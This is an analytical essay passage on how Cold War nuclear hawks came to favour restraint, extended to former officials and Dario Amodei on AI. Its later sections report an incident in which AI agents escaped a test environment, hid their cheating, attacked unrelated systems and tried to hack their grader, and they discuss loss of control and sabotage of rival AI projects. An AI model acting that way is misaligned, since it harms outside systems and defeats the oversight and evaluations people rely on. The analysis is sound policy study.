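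Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) reports the same pattern. His experts generally tended to be overconfident and cling to old beliefs, but those who liked simple explanations and wanted questions settled did so more strongly.

This can be overstated. *Long range subjective probability*, which re-examines the same project's old forecasts, argues that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Even the hedgehogs moved a little on average. Several small revisions could add up to a turn over twenty years without any dramatic moment to describe in a memoir.

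### Leaders after Vietnam

Far more people change their position when a policy fails visibly. In February 1976 the political scientists Ole Holsti and James Rosenau sent a questionnaire to 4,290 prominent Americans, including military officers, business executives, editors, clergy and diplomats, and 2,282 replied. Respondents said whether they had wanted victory, complete withdrawal or something in between, both early and late in the Vietnam War. *Cold War Axioms in the Post-Vietnam Era* (Holsti and Rosenau, 1978) uses the term "converted critics" for people who wanted complete withdrawal late in the war but not early on.

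Converts made up 38 per cent of the sample and 53.8 per cent of its members in the media. Among military officers, those who had wanted victory throughout outnumbered those who had always wanted to withdraw by more than twenty to one, while among educators those who had always wanted to withdraw led by four to one. Officers had seen far more of the war than educators had, so if exposure to a failing policy were enough to turn people against it, the ratios should have been closer, though people who choose a military career presumably start out more hawkish.

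The 38 per cent figure depends on memory, because Holsti and Rosenau asked both questions in 1976. If these leaders misremembered their earlier views as McNamara and Nitze did, some converts will have said they opposed the war all along, and the true figure is higher. But the figure also counts people who had only been unsure at the start.

At least a few of the converts who gave up on the war must have kept the thinking behind it, because two-thirds of the sample still accepted the domino theory, the idea that when one country falls to communism its neighbours soon follow. In Nye's terms, these converts had changed their means.

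Holsti and Rosenau also measured how strongly people's records on Vietnam were linked to their other opinions, using a coefficient that is 0 when there is no link and rises as the link gets stronger. It was 0.54 for opinions on the domino theory but only 0.27 for opinions on the importance of worldwide arms control. Part of the gap may be because strong majorities rated arms control very important, which left little disagreement to explain. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that people who turn toward one kind of restraint will also turn toward another.

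The share of hawks who turned against the Vietnam War is probably higher than the share who would turn toward restraint on nuclear policy. The war had killed some fifty thousand Americans and cost $150 billion, and everyone could see the result. Deterrence has never failed in that way, so no event has forced its supporters to choose between defending it and admitting a mistake.

### Leaders after the Cold War

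Holsti and Rosenau (1979), in *Vietnam, Consensus, and the Belief Systems of American Leaders*, predicted that the new divisions were "unlikely to change soon or casually" without another shock on the scale of Pearl Harbor or Vietnam. A decade later the Soviet empire fell apart, and this time researchers had a panel survey, which questioned the same American opinion leaders more than once between 1988 and 1992.

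The leaders revised their view of the Soviet Union but kept most of their other opinions. In *The convergence of American elites' domestic beliefs with their foreign policy beliefs*, Murray, Cowden and Russett (1998) call the leaders' general attitudes to military force and international cooperation "remarkably stable". They suggest that these attitudes belong to a wider liberal or conservative outlook, which events abroad do little to change. In *The role of "enemy images" and ideology in elite belief systems*, Murray and Cowden (1999) found that a leader's earlier stance strongly predicted the later one. According to Murray's *Anchors against Change*, domestic politics shaped leaders' attitudes to foreign policy more than their view of the Soviet Union did.

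This is the best evidence available against expecting many hawks to turn when a rival becomes less threatening, but it doesn't rule out a shift by the whole group. If every leader had become somewhat less keen on military spending, the hawks would still have been more hawkish than the doves, and their old answers would still have predicted their new ones.

The panel covered opinion leaders of all kinds, few of whom are likely to have known much about war plans. Herron, Gormley and colleagues (2000) instead interviewed fifty nuclear security specialists between June 1999 and March 2000 for *Mass and Elite Views on Nuclear Security*. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, supported the project. The participants included Schlesinger, Gaffney, Butler and General Larry Welch, who had run Strategic Air Command a few years before Butler. The interviewers asked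 whether abolition was desirable and feasible, and whether precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones, as Nitze argued in October 1999.

The researchers sorted the fifty into four groups, each with similar views among its members and large differences from the others. Ten years after the Berlin Wall opened, people who had followed the same events professionally still disagreed about what those events meant for nuclear weapons. But the researchers had picked their subjects to illustrate a wide range of opinion, so they were almost bound to find separate groups, and the size of each group doesn't indicate how common its view was. The data also can't show whether any individual expert changed his mind, because the researchers interviewed each person only once. Earlier rounds of the project had surveyed weapons laboratory staff, members of the Union of Concerned Scientists and state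 legislators once each. The general public was the only group they surveyed repeatedly, and they drew a new sample every time.

### Scoring the cases

The table below scores the four explanations for each of the main Cold War turns. "Strong" means the explanation accounts for much of the turn or its timing and good evidence supports it. "Weak" means it adds little or conflicts with the dates. "Untestable" means judging it would take private records or comparisons that don't exist. The scores are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with several.

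| Turn | New information | Personal exposure | Leaving office | Coalition incentives | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara, limits on missiles and missile defence, 1966–67 | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | For life |
| McNamara, no first use, published 1982–83 | Untestable | Untestable | Strong | Weak | For life, and it widened |
| Joint Chiefs in 1963 and Jackson in 1972, support for treaties | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Jackson opposed SALT II |
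| Reagan, agreements with Moscow, 1984–87 | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | To the end of his presidency |
| Butler, cuts made in command, 1991–94 | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | At least twenty years |
| Butler, call for abolition, 1996 | Strong | Untestable | Strong | Weak | At least twenty years |
| Nitze, unilateral abolition, 1999 | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Five years, until his death |
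| Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn, 2007 | Strong | Weak | Weak | Untestable | At least four years as a group |

Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev count here as new information because he learned about an opponent from them. The coalition score for the four 2007 signatories is "untestable" because they gave one another political cover, and nobody can know which of them would have signed alone.

These scores don't give odds, because the people compared are famous converts and holdouts, not a random sample. Even a random sample this small would settle very little. If half of all hawks eventually turned, four picked at random would all be holdouts one time in sixteen. The comparison also has only eight turns with which to judge four explanations, and two of those turns are McNamara's and two are Butler's. Anyone scoring the cases already knows how each one ended, which makes it tempting to find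 a cause that fits.

The comparison can still show that a factor isn't necessary for a turn, or isn't enough to cause one.

Personal exposure fails both tests. The 2007 authors turned without a recent scare, and Weinberger and Franklin Miller knew the war plan but did not draw Butler's conclusions from it. In the table, exposure is rated "strong" only for the cuts Butler made in command.

Leaving office isn't necessary either, since McNamara in 1967, Reagan, and Butler in Omaha all turned toward restraint while they held power. Leaving office is best understood as affecting what a person says in public. It scores strongly only for turns that took the form of an article or a speech, and it led Perle and Rogers to voice their hawkish dissent more loudly.

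### Why the same news moved some of them

New information comes closest to being necessary for a turn toward restraint. Every turn in the table scores strongly on it except the bargains, where beliefs hardly changed, and McNamara's rejection of first use, a view he may have held all along. But new information is not enough, because the hawks who did not turn had read the same news.

Kissinger and Schlesinger both knew that more countries were acquiring the bomb, and each drew the conclusion that followed from the theory he already held. Kissinger and his co-authors thought that each new nuclear state made deterrence less reliable. Schlesinger saw the arsenal as protection for allies, so he thought each new nuclear state made them need it more. Reagan likewise expected communism to fail, and could treat Gorbachev as proof that he had been right. The converts whose reasoning is best documented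 seem to have turned when an event gave them a reason they already accepted. That fits the panel studies, in which people's basic outlooks persisted even through the end of the Cold War.

Explaining a hawk's turn by his earlier beliefs risks being circular, because one can always find some old belief that fits after the fact. The belief needs to have been written down before the turn. Nitze wrote his down in a 1976 article, though that belief doesn't explain his last step to abolition. Anyone trying to predict the next turn should look for what a hawk has already written about why the weapon is useful, then ask what event would undercut that reason, although Perle's case shows that even this method can fail.

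### Which turns lasted

Turns made in exchange for concessions were the least durable. Jackson's support for treaties, for example, ended with SALT II. Hawks whose beliefs changed generally held their new position for as long as they kept speaking about it, and McNamara's became more radical with age.

That comparison makes the believers look better than it should, though, because most of them were no longer in charge of anything. McNamara in 1967, Reagan and Butler held their new views while in power, and only Reagan and Butler turned much of those views into policy. None of the men in the table who called for abolition after leaving government returned to a senior post where he would have had to act on it.

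## Former officials and defence strategists on AI

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a survey of 111 people who work on national security, including retired generals and former under secretaries. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent. This doesn't establish that security officials are turning against AI as Butler and Perry turned against nuclear weapons. The respondents disagreed about whether to speed up or slow down, and a single survey can't show whether their views had changed. Former officials who have written about AI under their own names are more useful here, because some of them left a record of their earlier views.

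### Alarmed, but split on what to do

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that 87 per cent of their respondents were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of that group had worked in the Defense Department. Each respondent answered more than seventy questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

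The respondents' median forecasts were that AI would match humans in every field by 2032 and significantly surpass them by 2038, although twenty people thought it would never get that far ahead.

On loss of control, 87 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, but the answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent. Some of this variation may come from the wording, since "outside human control" could describe an AI that seizes power or one that briefly escapes a test. Many respondents probably had something milder than a takeover in mind. Only 26 per cent of respondents saw a chance of 10 per cent or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050.

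The researchers also asked what risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents said less than 1 per cent, an eighth said 20 per cent or more, and a quarter were too uncertain to give a figure. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent rated the actual risk at or above their own limit.

That result is based on 56 people. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The 61 per cent combines the first two groups. They total 34 people, fewer than a third of the whole sample, and some of the nine may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit. In the foreword, the retired air force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, nevertheless refer to "a majority of respondents". According to a heading in the appendix, most experts put the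 risk above their limit, which isn't true even of the 56.

Still, these 25 or so people work in national security and think their country is running a risk of mass death that it shouldn't accept. Yet respondents were split on the trade-off between speed and safety, with 38 per cent wanting a balance, 32 per cent leaning towards safety and 29 per cent leaning towards speed. The last two groups differ by three or four people.

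Fear of China could explain why widespread alarm produced little agreement. About 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the country, compared with 39 per cent for humans gradually ceding control to AI. Respondents also had less confidence in international coordination than in any other safeguard listed. If people think that AI is dangerous, that it is more dangerous in Chinese hands and that agreements rarely work, they have a coherent reason to carry on. The published figures don't show how many respondents reasoned this way.

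The limits respondents supported vary in how much the United States would have to sacrifice. Almost all of them, 96 per cent, wanted only humans to decide on using nuclear weapons, which would not require the country to give up anything it now wants. A smaller majority, 56 per cent, would forbid weapons that kill without human authorisation, and 61 per cent favoured arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. None of these limits would slow frontier AI, the most capable general models. The closest the survey came to measuring support for slowing it was a question about which kind of AI the country should develop first. Only 10 per cent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

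### Who answered, and who paid

IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 to anyone who finished. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this method probably over-represents people who already see AI as an important policy issue. It almost certainly does, because 93 per cent of the respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy and 85 per cent worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Shanahan and Reiner write that they chose the sample size to keep the group from being too biased in either direction, but a larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who is invited.

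The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, funded the survey as IST's partner. It published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The questions don't look slanted, and IST says its funders have no control over its conclusions. But officials who think fears about AI are overblown may have been less willing to spend up to fifty minutes on a survey with that sponsor.

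Press coverage grouped serving and former officials together, as in the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*. The distinction matters because when the nuclear converts spoke out depended heavily on when they left office. The IST report does not give separate figures for the two groups in its main text or appendices, so nobody can tell whether the former officials were more worried. The answers were confidential, which should have reduced any difference by giving serving officials less reason to hide doubts.

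The survey gives only a hint of change over time. Several respondents wrote that their forecasts had shortened in recent months, but these are memories, and McNamara's and Nitze's show how unreliable memories can be. IST could get much better evidence by questioning the same people again, as researchers did with American opinion leaders between 1988 and 1992. A second round would also help show whether vivid events change security officials' views. Six days after the first survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a security test and attacked a real company's systems, and other developers and testers soon reported similar incidents.

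### Eric Schmidt and deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported in 2021, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was his vice-chair. In his testimony for NSCAI (2021), Work told Congress that winning the technology competition would "be expensive and require a significant change in mindset". In the letter introducing the commission's report, he and Schmidt warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". But the commission did favour one limit: it wanted Washington to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

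Schmidt opposed the six-month pause in 2023, arguing that it would "simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. By December 2024 he was worried about AI systems that could improve themselves and wanted someone ready and able to shut them down, according to Fortune (2024).

Three months later Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three were especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Suppose a company made 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that worked a hundred times as fast as a human. Even if progress became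 only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. They wrote that if anyone started such a process at full speed with present safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

Their answer is a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The argument runs as follows:

1. A country that races to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it succeeds. If it keeps control of the system it can dominate them, and if it loses control everyone is in danger.
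2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it, and they can. Large data centres are easy to find and can't be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and spies or hackers could still get in.
3. The rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model during training. If that failed they could attack cooling systems or power plants, and in the last resort bomb the data centre.
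4. A country that expects all this won't make the attempt.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this was already roughly the situation, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable. In their view, governments should tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities, and allow some form of inspection so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots.

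Only part of this counts as restraint. Threatening to wreck a rival's project does not limit one's own. But the three authors also opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had recommended, and they wanted formal understandings that neither side would fortify its data centres. They modelled this on the ABM Treaty, which had kept both superpowers vulnerable. If the American government followed this advice, it would be accepting a limit on its own technology.

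*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the United States would give up little by forgoing a bid for dominance, because the bid would fail anyway. Nitze similarly proposed in 1999 to give up weapons he had come to think useless. The paper also has a long section on staying competitive, which calls for more chip factories at home and more AI in weapons and military command. Schmidt accepted a limit on one kind of project but wanted to compete hard everywhere else.

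Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, so each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Deterrence by sabotage has the same problem, because a government can only punish a dangerous project if it can find it and tell it apart from an ordinary one. They might reply that a threat of force gives countries a reason to comply, which a voluntary pause lacks, and that spies need no permission. That is a fair answer on enforcement, but if spies and inspectors can identify a dangerous project reliably enough to justify bombing a data centre, they can probably monitor a treaty too.

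Schmidt's record since then doesn't show a conversion to restraint. In January 2025 he called for American investment in open-source AI to counter the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). The March paper called a policy of no restrictions, including continued open release of advanced models, neither credible nor coherent. He may have had different models in mind, or the paper may reflect Hendrycks's views more than his. That December, in *How the U.S. Can Lead*, Schmidt (2025) put the contest between the United States and China first among several races and called the stakes "immense".

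In October 2026 he sounded more conciliatory. He told a conference in San Francisco that the American lead had shrunk from a year or two to about six months, that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not an enemy. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious reason to publicise these remarks, reported them in *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), published two days after the conference, summarised an interview in which he said that companies and countries unable to adapt to the speed of AI would end up on the margins of history.

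So Schmidt has not changed his 2023 position on whether to pause. His position on superintelligence concerned a largely new subject, and new information about self-improving systems is the most natural explanation for it. Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, suggests looking at incentives as well. He argues that many people who describe AI as a national security matter would gain if the government agreed. Leading AI companies would become trusted suppliers that newcomers could not easily displace. Defence contractors would win more business, and Wang's company had just received a large contract. Safety advocates such as Hendrycks would find Republicans readier to regulate a strategic weapon than a commercial product.

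Leicht's account fits Schmidt's two co-authors better than it fits him. Schmidt still calls AI "our industry", as in the remark TechRadar used as its headline, *'Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'*, but a threat to bomb data centres is hard to explain as an attempt to promote that industry. Incentives may better explain why the three could agree on a document than what Schmidt believes.

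### Kissinger's last subject

Schmidt wrote two books on AI with Henry Kissinger, who took up the subject in his nineties. In October 2023, weeks before he died at 100, Kissinger published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs* with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. They wanted the leaders of the United States and China to begin talks on limiting the dangers of AI. Only those two countries could then build the most advanced systems, and Kissinger and Allison thought they had a short time to agree on rules before the technology spread.

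They did not believe a pause or a ban would work. They argued that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Kissinger was therefore asking for less than he had in 2007, when he endorsed a world without nuclear weapons.

His reasoning was much the same, though. He had trusted two experienced nuclear powers more than many new ones, and in 2023 he wanted two powers to settle the rules for AI before more AI powers emerged. He seems to have applied an old theory to AI, a subject on which he had no earlier position to turn from. Retirement doesn't explain his view, since he had been out of office for 46 years, and the new information he was responding to was the technology itself.

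Kissinger's last book, written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out after his death. Leicht notes that it warns of instability if some countries have far better access to advanced AI than others. Leicht thinks treating AI as a military asset would make that inequality worse, an objection that also applies to *Superintelligence Strategy*.

### Shanahan, Buchanan, Ball and Mullen

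Shanahan led Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and then became the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In the IST foreword, he and Reiner write that algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest", where testing falls short and when the stakes are highest. They call this the hardest-won lesson of the Pentagon's early experience, and they would rather money went to testing than to "the capability race everyone is already running".

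They still want the armed forces to redesign how they fight around AI, and they warn that the side which treats reorganisation as optional will respond too slowly. Shanahan was already cautious in September 2019, while he was still in uniform and running the centre. He told a conference that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the Defense Department, but that he drew the line at nuclear command and control. His view seems consistent, and direct experience of unreliable systems probably shaped it before he retired. That kind of personal exposure is closer to Butler's three years with the target list than to watching a frightening film.

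Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's White House adviser on AI, has been consistent too. He said on ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he joined the administration already convinced that computing power was important, and that officials spent 2021 and 2022 putting chip export controls in place. He was proud that they had acted before ChatGPT made everyone else pay attention. Export controls limit what a rival can buy, so supporting them isn't restraint, and a hawk can favour them both before and after turning toward restraint.

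On 4 May 2026, Buchanan and Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, published an article in the New York Times. In the opening passage, quoted by Currier (2026) in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, they wrote that AI had become so powerful that it posed "immediate risks to national security" and that Washington lacked urgency. They also mentioned the competition with authoritarian powers. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they recommended tighter export controls and mandatory safety audits for the most advanced models.

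Ball may have changed his position on audits, which would limit American companies. In 2024 he was a prominent critic of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and hire independent auditors. But he had objections to the bill besides the audits, and in 2025 he proposed that private bodies audit companies that volunteered, in return for protection from lawsuits. If the wiki's summary is right, he has since gone from supporting voluntary audits to supporting compulsory ones, a real but modest change. He was also more a sceptic of regulation than a military hawk.

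The article's timing is consistent with a response to new information, since it appeared a month after leading American companies had held back new models because they were so good at hacking. Ball had also left the White House in August 2025, which made it easier for him to criticise the government's lack of urgency. Each man had a co-author from the other party, which gave both some political cover, as it had for the four statesmen in 2007.

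Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2007 to 2011, went furthest by signing the October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed it. The prohibition counts as restraint because the United States would have to give up a technology in which it leads.

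But a signature is very little evidence of how someone reached a view. Mullen and Rice had both held very senior posts and were willing to take a position on a new subject, but neither was known for arguing that America should race to superintelligence, so the statement doesn't show a turn. Mullen had also supported New START as chairman, so limits on American technology were not new to him. Both had been out of the relevant jobs for years and risked little by signing. To score either of them on the four explanations, one would need to know what they had read or heard about AI beforehand.

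### Former officials who want to keep the lead

Other former officials responded to the same developments in spring 2026 by becoming more determined to keep China behind. The Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, written by a former deputy senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, called April 2026 a turning point because the models that American companies held back were extremely powerful cyberweapons. It concluded that Washington must block Chinese access to the most advanced technology. Ball and Buchanan reacted to the same models by asking for audits at home as well. This difference resembles the split between Kissinger and Schlesinger over the spread of nuclear weapons.

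Some strategists think the government isn't competing hard enough with China. A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent, criticised the administration's AI Action Plan for mentioning China only twice and said it "lacks geopolitical perspective" (NIPP 2026). The paper was just as critical of the new defence strategy's hope of a "decent peace" with Beijing. Its author judged AI policy by how well it served the rivalry, much as Nitze judged treaties by the balance of forces.

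In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for a strategy of "restraint" that does not require any limits on AI. By restraint they mean fewer military commitments abroad and less worry about China's progress in AI. They expect the strategy to lead to looser regulation at home, so that American technology companies can grow.

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, is probably the best-known former official to argue for preserving the American lead. In a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article, he and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the incoming administration to tighten export controls so that China could not catch up. Amodei has since come to favour slowing down.

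## Dario Amodei: a company head who came to favour slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. Less than eight months earlier, he had described the idea of substantially slowing the technology as "fundamentally untenable". As with Reagan, leaving office can't explain the change, because Amodei was still running Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

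Amodei's record is also easier to check than those of the older converts. McNamara and Nitze described their earlier views from memory, sometimes inaccurately, whereas Amodei published his at the time. But he wrote his essays partly for customers, investors and regulators, and without his private papers nobody can be sure he believed everything in them.

Amodei differs from the Cold War hawks in other ways too. He is not a security official, and he is a hawk only about China. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", as quoted by the journalist Alex Shultz in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). He never thought AI was safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he was working on its risks by 2016 and later helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lead the others to follow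 its example. His company also sells the technology he wants to slow down, so any rule he proposes will affect its profits and those of its competitors.

### Five essays side by side

Before the two pacing essays, Amodei discussed AI and China in three others: *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

| Essay | On the pace of AI | On China |
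|---|---|---|
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | Companies in democracies must have better models than China's | Stop it from getting millions of advanced chips |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Substantial slowing is "fundamentally untenable" | Authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | No speed limit, but compulsory testing before release | Expand and tighten the chip controls |
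| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Slow down | Keep the controls and try to coordinate on safety |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026 | A legal waiting period before new models can help build better ones, but no pause | Keep the controls and try to coordinate on safety |

In January 2025 Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If China could get that many, he thought it might put more of its talent and money into military uses than the United States did and take a commanding lead. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would have these models to themselves, at least for a while. He wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

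A year later, in the 20,000-word essay of January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), he argued against slowing down. He thought the formula for powerful AI was too simple for anyone to suppress. If companies in democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, he argued, authoritarian governments would keep going, and he could see no way to persuade or compel them to stop.

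By June he wanted binding regulation. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. He proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. These rules would limit what companies could release, but not how fast they could improve their models. He acknowledged that AI might one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need tougher measures, but he thought it was too early to impose them.

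In June he was still a hawk on foreign policy. He wanted democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, and he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this worldview striking.

### Why he changed his mind

One of the two reasons Amodei gave in September was recursive self-improvement, which he called the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

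His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's system attacked the company Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Martin explains in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI had effectively lost control of a swarm of AI agents. They broke out of a contained test environment to cheat on their tasks, and hid what they were doing. Amodei added that they had attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack the system grading them.

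The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm would do if it behaved as badly. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, using a network of hijacked computers and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This personal forecast depended on capabilities growing much faster than safeguards. He acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and said every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

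The timing fits the new information explanation, since the essay appeared within two months of OpenAI's disclosure. But Amodei had known for years that AI might build better AI. In January 2025 this was one of his reasons for wanting the United States to get ahead, because self-improvement could make a lead permanent. By September 2026 he saw it as a reason to slow down, because he had changed his estimate of how soon it would happen and how well anyone could control it. An early lead in self-improving AI is worth much less if the country that holds it can't control the AI. The best documented Cold War converts also turned toward restraint when events undercut a reason they had already accepted.

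Neither development answers his January objection that China would not stop, because both concern the danger of AI. He also gave a different reason for having opposed the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He said it "made little sense" because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time, and he compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, and he may have believed both reasons. But it suggests that he was only waiting for better models, when in January 2026 he still thought a substantial slowdown was impossible.

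### A slowdown limited by the lead

The September plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in strict order:

1. Each leading AI company gives independent evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes that difficult.
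3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei turned his old objection into a limit on the slowdown. According to Alex Shultz, Amodei wrote that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would then either run the risks the Americans were trying to avoid, or avoid them and be able to dominate democracies militarily.

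Chip controls are therefore essential to the plan, since a bigger lead allows a longer slowdown. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But in May Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had estimated that the best American systems were "at least several months" ahead of China's. It said that tighter controls, along with measures to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Without a lead of that size, or an agreement with Beijing, his own rule wouldn't allow the extra year or two he wanted.

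The May paper also shows that the turn was smaller than it first appears. In it, Anthropic argued that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions, and that safety talks with China would go best if the United States was well ahead. The company already thought a lead would allow for caution, and in September Amodei proposed using some of that lead to slow down.

His position on chips hardly changed. In July, when supporters of open models accused Anthropic of trying to restrict such models, he replied that he opposed selling chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). His November essay again called for "holding the line on export controls", and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on chips and chipmaking that he supported. He still thought that pausing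 AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". In Nye's terms this was simple learning, because Amodei still wanted democracies to build powerful AI safely and ahead of China but had changed his mind about how fast they should go.

### Fourteen days

In November Amodei proposed a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the overall pace of AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to improve future ones.

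Anthropic would meanwhile wait 14 days on its own. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that this period could grow. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also delaying its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", and moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

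Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scornful. He wrote that if six more generations of models take AI beyond Anthropic's power to stop it, waiting 14 days each time would gain 84 days. He thinks a company that might be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

The same calculation is more favourable to the proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei wanted. The number of generations is a guess, though, and a company could keep improving its models during each wait with human researchers and older AI, so the real delay would be shorter.

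Häggström is right that Amodei wants the law to require much more than he will do alone. Amodei's reason is that if only Anthropic waited 90 days, its rivals could overtake it and the frontier would keep moving. That is also the standard argument for staying in an arms race, and it would justify almost any pace as long as someone else was going faster.

### What Anthropic could lose or gain

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published the September essay, so he had a strong reason not to tell investors that its products were improving too quickly. Martin describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. AI stocks fell in the days after the essay.

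A company in the lead could also gain if everyone slowed down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was by then winning the race, and that he favours rules requiring other companies to adopt practices Anthropic already has. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that weekend that safety concerns would delay his company's listing.

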